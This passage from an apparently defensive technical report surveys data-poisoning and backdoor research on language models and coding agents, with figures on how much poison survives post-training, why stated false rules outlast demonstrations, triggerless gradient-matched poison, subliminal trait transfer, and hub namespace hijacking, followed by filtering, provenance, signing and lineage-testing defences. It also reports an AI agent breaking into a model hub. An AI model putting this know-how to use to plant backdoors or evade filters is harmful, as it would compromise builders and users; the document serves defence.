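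The table also exaggerates the difference between the triggers, because part of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% probably comes from the tasks they appeared in. The team added the rare string to unrelated tasks, such as listing files, and excluded tasks that involved downloading or installing anything. The ordinary paths appeared in requests to set up a system, where downloading and running a script is natural.

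Models trained without poison never issued the attacker's command on the test prompts. After post-training, the poisoned models never issued it on a standard set of command-line tasks, and issued it on at most 0.06% of tries when the team removed the rare string from its test prompts. The team didn't run a matching test for the ordinary trigger, which would have used the same setup requests with a different company's name in the path, so the results don't show how precisely that backdoor is limited to the intended target.

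Before post-training, the backdoor was barely visible in most of the runs. With the rare string as the trigger, it worked on only 0.4% of prompts in the 4-billion-weight model, because the model had not yet learned the conversation format in which an agent receives requests. Clean supervised fine-tuning taught it the format and raised the figure to 13.1%. The figure was 13.8% after preference training and 10.5% after reinforcement learning. For the ordinary trigger, the figures after the same three stages were 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7%. A builder who tested only the base weights, even with the right trigger, could have concluded that they were almost harmless.

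The poisoning did not show up on standard benchmarks either. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

### Why a stated rule worked better than examples

Declarations were far more effective than demonstrations. In the finished 4-billion-weight agents, declarations succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary trigger, and demonstrations on 3.2%. With the rare string, declarations succeeded on 10.5% and demonstrations on 0.0%.

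Hu and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of poison teach different things. A demonstration teaches the model to give a certain reply in a certain kind of conversation. Clean post-training then supplies thousands of conversations with other replies, which can overwrite the pattern. A declaration teaches the model a false rule about how computer systems work, which the model treats as fact. Clean examples show the model how to use commands but don't correct the rule, so the model can still apply it in a new format.

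The results for new file paths fit this explanation. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4-billion-weight models succeeded on 92.0% of prompts with paths they had never seen and 92.2% with paths from the poison, so they had evidently learned a general rule about such paths. The explanation also fits the one behaviour that did not survive in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, obedience to harmful requests. Safety training directly counteracts that behaviour but does not address a made-up rule for file paths.

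Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Demonstrations almost never worked at any stage, so it is hard to tell whether post-training erased the pattern or pretraining never taught it in a usable form. The declarations also came in 50 styles of document and the demonstrations in only 20, and that variety may have helped the rule generalise. Whatever the cause, builders cannot protect themselves just by removing text that looks like a chat transcript.

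### Reconciling 250 documents with 500,000

Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison. In single runs of the 4-billion-weight model with declarations and the rare string, the attack succeeded on 0.8% of prompts with 50,000 poisoned documents (0.01% of tokens) and on 1.4% with 2,500 (0.0005%). That is about 8 and 14 prompts out of 1,000, so the difference is probably noise. With 250 documents, the finished agents never issued the command in five runs covering all three model sizes.

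By the same ratio, the 0.1% in the main experiment is about 500,000 documents, or 2,000 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues reported. However, their documents were about 1,680 tokens each, compared with about 200 in the main experiment, so comparing token counts is fairer.

| Experiment | Poison | Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 250 documents, 0.42 million tokens | Gibberish | Worked at every size, before post-training |
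| Zhang and colleagues | 1 million tokens | Gibberish | Survived clean post-training |
| Hu and colleagues, rare string | 2,500 documents, 0.5 million tokens | Attacker's command | 1.4% of prompts after post-training |
| Hu and colleagues, rare string | About 500,000 documents, 100 million tokens | Attacker's command | 10.5% of prompts after post-training |
| Hu and colleagues, ordinary path | About 500,000 documents, 100 million tokens | Attacker's command | 92.7% of prompts after post-training |

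With roughly half a million tokens of poison, one experiment reliably produced gibberish and the other produced a command on about one prompt in 70. The difference is not very surprising, because any nonsense counts as gibberish, but the command works only if the agent reproduces a particular web address exactly, in a situation that calls for a different command. The agents had also been through three stages of clean post-training.

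The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour, so it is not a general threshold for poisoning a model. In the only experiment that achieved reliable control of an agent, it took over 200 times as many tokens. Other attacks might need less if they are more cleverly designed, so 250 is not a safe lower limit either.

It is also unclear whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data matters more for agents. When Hu and colleagues used 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the attack succeeded on 0.6% of prompts for a model with 0.6 billion weights, 20.8% for one with 1.7 billion and 0.8% for one with 4 billion. The models were trained on different amounts of text, so the poisoned share also differed, but success did not consistently rise or fall with either that share or model size. Each result comes from a single run, and repeated runs in the main experiment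 varied widely, so these results don't show whether number or share matters more.

At Graf and colleagues' rate of 0.13%, an attacker who wanted to place 500,000 documents through comments on web pages would have to try nearly 400 million pages and post about 13 million comments. Even their estimate for 250 documents is optimistic, because it combines results for two different kinds of text. They tested readable comments that averaged 37.5 words. Souly and colleagues' documents were perhaps thirty times as long and full of random tokens, so a quality filter would be more likely to reject them.

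Planting 500,000 documents is much easier for someone who supplies a whole data set. They do not have to get past thousands of separate websites, and could supply documents in any style that the builder's filters accept. Even the agent poisoned with 2,500 documents, which issued the command in about 7 of every 10,000 tries, could compromise many machines if it had millions of users.

### Poison that never contains the trigger

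All the poisoned text described so far contains both the trigger and the behaviour, so a builder who knew either one could search for it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed that neither has to appear in the training text.

Their method relies on how training changes weights. Each example pushes the weights in some direction, which mathematicians call a gradient. The researchers began with a secret pair, a random prompt and a random response, and calculated the direction in which training on that pair would push a model similar to the target. They then searched for other texts that push in nearly the same direction, by maximising

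cos(gradient of the secret pair, gradient of the poison text).

The cosine is 1 when two directions match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. A model that trains on enough of these texts moves closer to learning the secret pair, even though the pair never appears in its training data.

The researchers tested this on models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights, with poison making up less than 0.005% of the tokens. They checked whether the secret response appeared among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. An unrelated model would have a given random token in its top 20 about once in 2,500 times. The secret response appeared in the largest model's top 20 so often that the probability of this happening by chance was below 10⁻⁵⁵.

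Bouaziz and colleagues intended the method to let owners of data sets prove that someone had trained on their data without permission. An attack would use the same mechanism, but it currently has serious weaknesses. The poison is mostly a jumble of unrelated words, and a standard quality filter caught every example. The attacker also needs to know how the target model divides text into tokens. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether the secret survives post-training. The experiment does show that searching a data set for a trigger, even the correct one, cannot prove that the data are clean.

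### Larger models and larger data sets

Souly and colleagues' results for the 72 models support the claim that size gave no protection against poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne conclude from this work that larger models are more vulnerable, which is a stronger claim than the results support. Hu and colleagues did find that larger agents were more vulnerable when the data and the poison were the same at every size. They saw no sign of this trend levelling off, but their largest model had only 4 billion weights.

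Graf and colleagues found the opposite after post-training. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on data in which 0.1% of tokens came from text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Before post-training, the poison raised the models' preference for the favoured company by about 19 to 21 percentage points at every size. After clean supervised fine-tuning, the increase was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. The test used only 20 comparisons for each of three pairs of companies, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the overall decline looks real.

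There are several possible reasons for the disagreement. Graf and colleagues' poison consisted of questions and answers, which resemble demonstrations more than declarations. A mild preference may also be easier to remove than a specific rule, because ordinary post-training data often include balanced comparisons of products. The answer may also depend on the backdoor. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, larger models were more likely to repeat private prompts, but size had no clear effect on the other behaviours.

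None of these experiments used a model close in size to a leading one. The largest model had 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens, while Kimi K2.5 has over a trillion weights. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents would make up about 0.000006% of Instella-MoE's 7.1 trillion pretraining tokens, roughly 1/27 of the smallest share they tested. Their result suggests that the attack might still work, but this is an extrapolation.

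Hu and colleagues' training also differed from modern practice in ways that could matter. Many developers now finish pretraining on selected, high-quality text, as AMD did with Instella-MoE. Hu and colleagues left this phase out and note that its effect on poison is unknown. Their reinforcement learning used only 200 short tasks, far less than a commercial agent would receive, and they tested only one fixed command. Nobody knows how much poison it would take to make a coding agent write subtle security flaws tailored to each project.

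Zhang and colleagues proposed that developers deliberately put harmless backdoors into their own large pretraining runs, in several amounts, and check which ones remain when the model is finished. Because the developers would know the triggers, they could measure both the attack success rate and the false triggering rate at full scale.

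## Choosing and screening training data

A builder can decide which sources go into a pretraining corpus, how much weight to give each one and which documents to remove, even though the corpus is too large to read in full. Good decisions make poisoning harder and reduce how much poisoned data reaches the model.

### Which sources to admit, and how much of each

Sorting sources by who can write to them helps. Anyone can post a comment or publish a code repository, but only people with access to a newspaper's archive can change it. A builder who used only closed sources would keep out most strangers, but would also lose most of the web and fall far short of the trillions of tokens in a modern pretraining run. In practice, builders use open sources and try to limit the damage that compromised data can do.

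A supplier's good record is limited evidence of trustworthiness, because an attacker can build one deliberately. In 2024 a programmer discovered that a volunteer on XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, had spent over two years earning the maintainers' trust before adding a backdoor to the tool. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* cites this case and warns that AI is more exposed, because people can inspect code but often treat data sets and weights as black boxes.

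After choosing a source, the builder copies it on a known date, computes a hash (a cryptographic fingerprint) of the copy, and trains only on copies that match. This stops the expired-domain attack described earlier, because someone who buys the domain later can't alter the copy. Keeping the copy takes storage space. A builder who has only a list of addresses and hashes must discard every page that no longer matches its hash, including pages that changed for innocent reasons.

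A hash doesn't protect against poison that was already in the data when the builder copied it, such as a Wikipedia edit timed just before a snapshot. Builders can partly address this by comparing two snapshots taken a month apart and keeping only passages that appear in both. Volunteers would normally remove the first edit before the second snapshot, so the attacker would have to time another edit correctly. However, the corpus would be at least a month out of date, and poisoned comments on sites without moderators would still get through.

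The builder can also limit how many documents it accepts from each source. With a limit of five per website or account, an attacker would need 50 websites or accounts to place 250 documents. That is a real obstacle for someone who has bought one domain, but a much smaller one for someone who already posts comments on thousands of sites. A strict limit would also exclude almost all the data from large, valuable sources, so the builder would have to exempt them, even though they are the sources most worth attacking.

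Giving some sources more weight can undo a limit on how much each source contributes. Builders often repeat the sources they consider best during training. If a source is used five times, 50 poisoned documents in it appear 250 times. The repeats may be less effective than 250 different poisoned documents, but it is safer to count every appearance toward the limit.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining filters with auditable records of what data a company used and where it came from. For each document, a useful record would list the source, the date it was copied, its hash, the filters it passed and the training stages that used it. Records do not block any data by themselves. An insider who can edit them can hide the evidence, so they need the tamper-proof logging that Banerjee and Aarne propose for the rest of a company's systems.

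### What different filters can catch

Deduplication, which removes copies and near-copies, takes little compute and defeats an attacker who posts one document 10,000 times. It would do little against the poison that Hu and colleagues made for their command-running agents, because they had the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write documents on 10,000 technical topics in 50 styles, for 500,000 possible combinations.

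All those documents did contain the attacker's web address. An address repeated 500,000 times should show up in a search for strings that appear in many unrelated documents but were absent from last year's copy of the web. An address repeated only 250 times would be much harder to spot, because new products and software releases also produce many strings of that kind.

Anomaly filters score how unusual a text is, for example by its perplexity. They are well suited to catching poison that contains random tokens, including the documents in the 250-document experiment. But they also delete good text that looks odd, such as tables, logs and writing in less common languages.

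Classifier filters use a model trained to recognise a particular kind of document. They work best when the builder can describe what to look for. For instance, Hu and colleagues' demonstrations were chat transcripts in 32 public formats, which a classifier could learn to recognise. However, the classifier is itself an ingredient that may be compromised, and running one over trillions of tokens is expensive.

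Poison written as ordinary prose is hard for any of these filters to detect. A poisoned change log might state that systems with a certain file path now need a certain installation step. Genuine change logs often contain similar statements. The poisoned one differs only in being false, and a filter could detect that only by checking it against reliable information about the systems concerned. The builder could remove every document that tells readers to download and run a script, but would lose many genuine installation guides, which a coding model needs.

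### How good a filter has to be

If N poisoned documents reach a filter that catches a share c of them, (1 − c)N get through. To keep that number below k, the builder needs

c > 1 − k/N.

Souly and colleagues' attack worked with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. They tested nothing in between, so a careful builder would aim to let no more than 100 into the training data.

| Poisoned documents reaching the filter | Catch rate needed to let through fewer than 250 | Catch rate needed to let through fewer than 100 |
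|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | Over 90% | Over 96% |
| 25,000 | Over 99% | Over 99.6% |
| 250,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.96% |

The Dolma 3 filters removed 94.5% of the comments that Graf and colleagues planted. At that rate, if about 4,500 planted comments reached the filters, 250 would get through. An attacker can compensate for a filter by planting more documents, and one that lets through one document in 20 only multiplies the attacker's work by 20.

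Combining filters helps if they make different mistakes. Two independent filters that each catch 90% of poisoned documents would together catch 99%, leaving 250 of 25,000. If 5% of the poisoned documents are invisible to both filters, the earlier formula for shared blind spots gives a combined catch rate of 94.7%, and about 1,300 documents get through.

A low rate of false alarms should do little harm if the discarded documents are spread across many subjects. A corpus of 100 billion tokens of web text contains roughly 155 million documents. A filter with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would discard about 155,000 good ones, which the builder would barely notice. Even a rate of 1% might be acceptable. But if most of the 155,000 were installation guides, the model could become noticeably worse at system administration.

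Checking the discarded documents by hand is much less practical. Suppose 2,500 of the documents are poisoned and the filter catches 90% of them. It flags 2,250 poisoned documents and 155,000 good ones, so only about one flagged document in 70 is poisoned. A person spending one minute on each would need about 2,600 hours. The builder therefore has to discard most of them unread, and may never find out about the attack.

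All these calculations assume that the catch rate stays the same, which is unlikely if the attacker can study the filter. Builders can make filters harder to study by keeping some of them secret, even from most of their own staff. They can also measure the catch rate by planting harmless poison in the data, ideally written by people who have not seen the filter.

### Late training stages, and tracing problems back

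The order of the data matters too. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, further clean pretraining gradually weakened the German-switching backdoor, but poison near the end of pretraining is followed by little clean training. It is therefore sensible to use open web text early and keep the last phases for recorded, unchanged copies from known suppliers. However, builders would most like to add new material in those last phases. This ordering is also only a partial defence, because when Hu and colleagues scattered poison at random through pretraining, the backdoor survived three stages of clean post-training.

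If a tester finds a bad behaviour, good records let the builder look for its cause. This is easy when the output contains a distinctive string, such as a web address. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes seconds to find exact matches between a model's output and trillions of tokens of training text.

When there is no such string, the builder can compare gradients. Let g_b be the direction of weight change that makes the bad behaviour more likely, and g_d the direction in which training on document d moves the weights. For a small training step of size η, the document's effect on the behaviour is roughly

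η (g_b · g_d).

The documents with the highest scores are the most suspicious. In principle, scoring could find even the poison that Bouaziz and colleagues designed, which never contains the trigger, because they chose those texts to push the weights in the direction the attack needs.

Computing g_d for every document takes about as much computation as training on the whole corpus again, so a builder would normally score only a selection. The scores are also approximate, since the weights were different when the model was trained on each document. And the builder needs an example of the bad behaviour to compute g_b, so they can use tracing to explain a backdoor that somebody has already triggered, but not to find an unknown one.

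### Post-training data sets

Post-training sets are small enough to examine much more closely. One person spending a minute on each example could read a set of 10,000 in about 170 hours. Reading a random sample takes less time but is less reliable. If 50 of the 10,000 examples are poisoned, a sample of 500 has a 92% chance of including at least one. If the same 50 are in a set of 100,000, the chance falls to 22% for a sample of that size. The reader also has to recognise the poisoned examples, which may contain nothing that looks harmful.

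Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, built a data set of this kind. Most of it was ordinary instructions and answers. In a small number of examples, a harmful question was followed by a trigger word, and the answer was the single word "Sure". An equal number had other harmful questions without the trigger, and the answer to each was a refusal. No answer in the set contained harmful information.

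The team fine-tuned two Llama models, with one billion and eight billion weights, and asked each model 100 new harmful questions that the original model had refused. When the training set contained more than about 50 poisoned examples, the models began nearly every answer to a question with the trigger with "Sure", and in 60% to 80% of cases they went on to give harmful content. Without the trigger, the smaller model gave harmful answers less than 15% of the time. The threshold hardly changed as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 examples, so the poison needed to make up about 5% of the smallest set but only about 0.5% of the largest.

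OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to give the same one-word answer but then stopped, and it almost never produced harmful content. The danger of the same data can therefore depend heavily on the starting model. When the team also removed the harmful questions from the training data, the smaller Llama model still gave harmful answers to about 20% of triggered questions, compared with about 5% of untriggered ones. This version needed about 150 poisoned examples.

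A filter that looks for harmful answers would miss all of this. Tan and colleagues suggest looking for patterns instead, such as many different prompts with the same one-word answer, or a word that keeps appearing at the end of prompts. Either check would probably have exposed their own data set, since 50 identical answers are easy to count. They acknowledge that several triggers would make the poison harder to find. An attacker could also vary the answers.

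The trigger may be a style of writing code rather than a word, as in *Poison with Style*. When a user's code was in that style, the poisoned models wrote code that failed to check inputs properly, a type of security flaw, in 95% of cases. Their scores on two standard programming tests fell by less than 5%. Searching the data for strange words would not find this trigger. Scanning for insecure code seems more promising but may also fail, since the researchers report that their attack withstood state-of-the-art defences.

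### Poisoned data for coding agents

In November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers and its AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, warned about post-training data for coding agents. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a poisoned data set or a poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) can lead an agent to run an attacker's code on the user's machine.

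*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which was published the same month and shares three authors with Microsoft's article, gives detailed measurements. The researchers fine-tuned two open-weight models on records of coding sessions, some of them poisoned, and tested the fine-tuned models in three harnesses. The attack succeeded up to 96.2% of the time. The trigger could be in anything the agent read while working, such as the output of a file search.

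The attacker in this study also controls the training and publishes the finished weights, so the 96.2% figure does not estimate what would happen if a builder downloaded a poisoned data set and trained on it with different settings. The poisoned sessions still give a screener a good idea of what to look for.

Builders often keep only the sessions in which the agent completed its task. This filter would remove sessions in which the attacker's command destroyed the project, but it would keep poisoned sessions in which the agent issued the command and still finished its task. The trigger was in a tool's output, so a screener who read only the agent's messages would see a strange command but not what triggered it.

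A person or model reading the poisoned sessions would also have had a good chance of noticing the attack, because the agent's reasoning explicitly noted the trigger and the command it was about to issue. When Syros and colleagues left this out, the attack almost stopped working. They had no need to disguise the reasoning, because in their scenario the victim never sees the data. Someone publishing a poisoned data set would want something less conspicuous, and might find wording that still works.

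Fine-tuning on the poisoned sessions also made the models worse at coding in general. Such a drop is a reason to look more closely at a new data set, but it is weak evidence of poison, because Syros and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning small coding models on clean data lowered their performance by about five percentage points. In their own experiments, a short period of reinforcement learning recovered most or all of the lost performance and left the backdoor in place. A builder who responded to the drop with more training, without checking the data, could therefore end up with a model that performs well but still has the backdoor.

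As with pretraining, letting one supplier provide all the data for a stage is risky. With several suppliers, a builder can train with and without each one's data and compare the results. A later section covers partitioned training, which develops this idea. Mixing suppliers won't reliably dilute the poison, however, because the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

### Data written by another model

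Having a model write training examples is much cheaper than paying people. The model that writes the examples is called the teacher, and the model trained on them is called the student. A teacher can pass on traits that nobody can see in the text, as well as the visible mistakes that used to be the main worry.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to act as though it loved owls, and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that was not a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. The original model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time, while the fine-tuned copy did so more than 60% of the time.

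The effect extended to harmful behavior as well as harmless preferences. In another experiment, the teacher was a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its lists. The student still gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of ordinary open-ended questions, while the original model gave none.

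Traits mostly failed to pass between different models, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which began training from the same initial weights, could pass traits to each other. This suggests that the signal is a pattern specific to one set of starting weights and has little to do with the meaning of the numbers.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps to explain why. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher has since changed by a small amount Δ_T. Let J be the matrix that describes how small changes in the weights alter the model's outputs on the training inputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

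Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T.

Comparing the two changes gives

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0.

Whatever the inputs, the student therefore never moves away from the teacher and normally moves closer. If the two models start from different weights, the student's J is different and the student could move away from the teacher. The proof covers only one small training step on the teacher's complete outputs. Real students take many steps on filtered text, so the proof explains the direction of the effect but can't be used to predict its size.

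Filtering by content fails here because the trait is spread across thousands of small choices between equally acceptable numbers, and no single example contains it. Cloud and colleagues tried using a model to identify the affected data, but it did not do so reliably.

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that most of the effect came from a small number of tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have chosen differently. Excluding those tokens from training mostly stopped the transfer, and paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. Rewriting the data may not be a reliable defence, however, because Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, modified the transfer method so that it still worked after a different model had paraphrased every example. They could also plant a true backdoor, with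 behaviour that appeared only in response to a password.

The most practical precaution is to avoid teachers that share starting weights with the student. AMD's Instella-MoE was trained from scratch, so it shared no starting weights with the Qwen models that wrote its preference pairs. A builder who downloads Qwen and fine-tunes it on examples from somebody's modified Qwen is in the situation Cloud and colleagues studied. Using a teacher with different starting weights removes that particular mechanism, but the paraphrasing result is a reason not to rely on this precaution completely. The builder also has to know which weights the teacher started from, and a data set on a public hub may name its teacher incorrectly or not at all.

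## Establishing where a model came from

A model hub usually shows a name, a description and a parent model for each upload, but the uploader writes all of this. A builder who wants to rely on this information needs provenance, which is evidence of who made an ingredient, what they made it from, and whether it has changed since. No available kind of provenance evidence shows that a model behaves well. For each kind, the last column of the table describes a backdoored model that would pass.

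| Evidence | What it shows | A bad model that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to a known copy | One that already had the backdoor when someone computed the hash |
| Signature | A particular person or organisation released it | One that its publisher unknowingly trained on poisoned data |
| Attestation | Which inputs and process the maker recorded | One trained exactly as recorded, on a poisoned data set |
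| Lineage test | It descends from a particular model | A backdoored copy of that model |
| Proof of training | The stated procedure and data really produce these weights | One whose stated data contains poison that nobody recognised |

### Getting the right files

Builders can check downloaded weights against a recorded hash, just as they check copies of training data. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash under SHA-256, a common standard. But the recorded hash has to come from somewhere safe, because an attacker who can replace the file on a web page can also replace a hash posted on the same page.

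Many builders skip this check and fetch a model by its name, which on Hugging Face has the form author/model. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed that this is risky because anyone can register an author's name after the author deletes their account. The researchers, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that Google's Vertex AI still offered models whose authors no longer had Hugging Face accounts. They registered one of the abandoned author names, uploaded their own model under the original model's name and deployed it through Vertex AI. Code in the upload gave them remote access to the environment running it. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models with missing authors and blocking their deployment.

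A deleted account normally breaks any program that depends on it, so the builder has some warning. A transfer can be worse because when a company moves its models to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names and existing code keeps working. If the company then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the redirect stops and the same code fetches the stranger's model.

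Builders can avoid this by specifying both the model's name and the hash of the revision they want. The stranger's repository would not contain that revision, so the download would fail. Keeping a private copy of the files is even safer.

Neither measure helps someone who chooses the wrong repository, and popularity on a hub is poor evidence of who published something. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter release, with a nearly identical description, that came with a program for stealing data from Windows computers. The copy was among the most popular repositories on the platform. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, it had over 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, but the figures were "almost certainly artificially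 inflated".

### Who released the files

A digital signature links a set of files to a publisher. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. When the publisher uses Sigstore, a public signing service, the process works like this:

1. The signing program computes a hash of every file in the release, including settings and the tokenizer, and writes the file names and hashes in a list, the manifest.
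2. The publisher logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a temporary key, and the program signs the manifest with the key. The certificate expires within minutes.
3. Sigstore adds the event to a public log that accepts new entries but does not let anyone quietly remove old ones. The log shows that the signing took place before the certificate expired.
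4. Before loading the model, the builder's program recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature, the log entry and the signer's identity.

Publishers can also use long-lived keys or their company's own certificates, in which case there may be no public log.

The identity check in the last step is easy to get wrong. Anyone can sign a backdoored model under their own name, and the signature will be valid. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore requires the builder to specify the expected identity and identity provider. The builder should get these from a source other than the upload, such as the publisher's website. The program that loads the model should also check the exact copy it is about to load, since someone could alter a file in shared storage after an earlier check.

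One manifest can cover the wrapper code and metadata as well as the weights, which the conjunctive attack described earlier makes necessary.

Signatures are especially useful if an attacker breaks into the hub. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent system broke in during July 2026 and gained access to some internal data sets and several service credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models. If the intruder had altered a signed model, verification would have failed, because the hub does not hold the publisher's signing key. But an intruder who controlled the publisher's login could have given a bad model a valid signature. The publisher might then find out only by checking the public log for signatures it did not make.

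Signing is still voluntary. HiddenLayer, which helped write the specification, reports that NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it. Until most publishers sign their models, a builder can infer very little from a missing signature.

### How the maker says it was made

An attestation is a signed statement about how something was made. For a model, it could list the hashes of the training data, base weights, code and finished weights, along with the training settings.

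Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a framework for grading statements about how software was built. Its *Build* track has three levels above zero. Level 1 requires a record of how the package was built, which mainly helps with mistakes and documentation. Level 2 requires a hosted build platform to produce and sign the record, which protects against tampering after the build. Level 3 also requires the platform to be hardened against tampering during the build.

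For a training run, level 3 would make it much harder for an engineer to swap the finished weights and invent a matching record. It would not stop the engineer from supplying a poisoned data set, because the platform would record and sign the correct hash of the poisoned data. Version 1.2 of SLSA adds a separate track for source code, which could cover the history of the training scripts.

A bill of materials for AI is an inventory of a model's components, training data sets, foundation models and software dependencies, as ralphbean describes it in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a proposal on GitHub. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for software inventories, now have fields for models and data sets. An inventory is most useful after someone discovers a problem with an ingredient. If someone found a backdoor in Kimi K2.5, for example, a company with good inventories could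 quickly list every product that contains the model. However, the supplier normally writes the inventory and can leave out an ingredient it wants to hide.

Official guidance already recommends much of this. The non-binding *AI Data Security* (2025), from security agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, advises organisations to track where their data came from, check it with hashes and use digital signatures for trusted revisions.

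Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to document their training, including the type and origin of the data, and to give documentation to companies that build on their models. Providers must also publish a summary of the training content. Those who release free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary. The exemption covers many of the available models, so a builder who downloads weights may have only the summary, which describes sources too broadly to check a particular file.

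From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of software and connected devices to draw up a bill of materials that covers at least the top-level software dependencies. The Act does not specifically require them to list training data.

### What the model descends from

A builder can test some claims about a model's ancestry without the supplier's help. A lineage test compares the model with a suspected parent. It could show that a supposedly original model is a fine-tuned copy of another, or find the descendants of a model that turned out to be compromised.

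Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that needs only black-box access, meaning the ability to send inputs and read outputs. The tester gives both models T short random prompts and calculates

μ = (number of prompts on which both choose the same next token) / T.

Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the tester computes the same rate, μᵢ, for each of several control models that are known not to be the parent. A standard test for comparing two rates uses

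z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2m(1 − m)/T),

where m is the average of μ and μᵢ. Suppose the model agrees with its suspected parent on 40% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 37%. Then z is about 1.4, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. With the same rates on 3,000 prompts, z is about 2.4 and the probability falls to 0.8%. The tester reports a parent only if the difference is significant against every control, using stricter thresholds for most of the comparisons to allow for their number. The formula treats the two rates as independent, although they come from the same prompts, so these probabilities are approximate.

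Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections of public models with 30 million to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80% to 90% of the true parent–child pairs, and 90% to 95% of the pairs it reported were correct. With more prompts, it found more true pairs but also reported more false ones, because it began to pick up similarities between models that were merely trained on similar data. The results also depended heavily on the choice of controls. With only four random controls, fewer than 10% of the reported pairs were correct in the more varied collection.

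Prompt format can also make the comparison less reliable. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) evaluates several tests by AUC, the probability that a related pair of models scores higher than an unrelated one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The next-token test had an AUC of 0.988 when every model received plain text, but only 0.556 when each model received prompts in its own recommended format, as it would in normal use.

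Stemma compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions rather than their exact wording. From 3,000 questions, it picks 40 on which the suspected parent gives a wrong answer confidently and consistently, preferring wrong answers that an unrelated model rarely gives. The score is the share of these wrong answers that the suspected descendant repeats when the options appear in different orders. In one example, a fine-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B repeated 39 of the 40 answers, while a smaller model from the Qwen3 series repeated 10. Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma had an AUC of 0.967 and detected 87.8% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate.

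That is good enough to check one suspicious model but not to search a whole hub. If 1,000 of Hugging Face's two million models were descended from a compromised one, Stemma would find about 880 of them at this threshold and wrongly flag about 20,000 others.

With white-box access, which means being able to inspect the weights, a builder can get much stronger evidence. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test whether two models grew from the same random starting weights. Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units, in an arbitrary order that fine-tuning leaves unchanged. The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the models are related, the first unit tends to match the first, the second the second, and so on. For h units, where dᵢ is the difference between the positions of unit i and its match,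 the statistic is

r = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₕ²) / (h(h² − 1)).

The value of r is 1 if every unit matches the one in the same position, and close to 0 if the matches are random. Because every order is equally likely for unrelated models, Zhu and colleagues can calculate the exact probability of a given r arising by chance, whatever data the models were trained on. They tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One model in these related pairs had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after it was derived from its parent.

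A builder who can obtain a teacher model's weights can use this test to avoid teachers that share the student's starting weights. This is the precaution against hidden traits described earlier. A student is independent under this test if it began from different random weights, even if it learned from the teacher's outputs.

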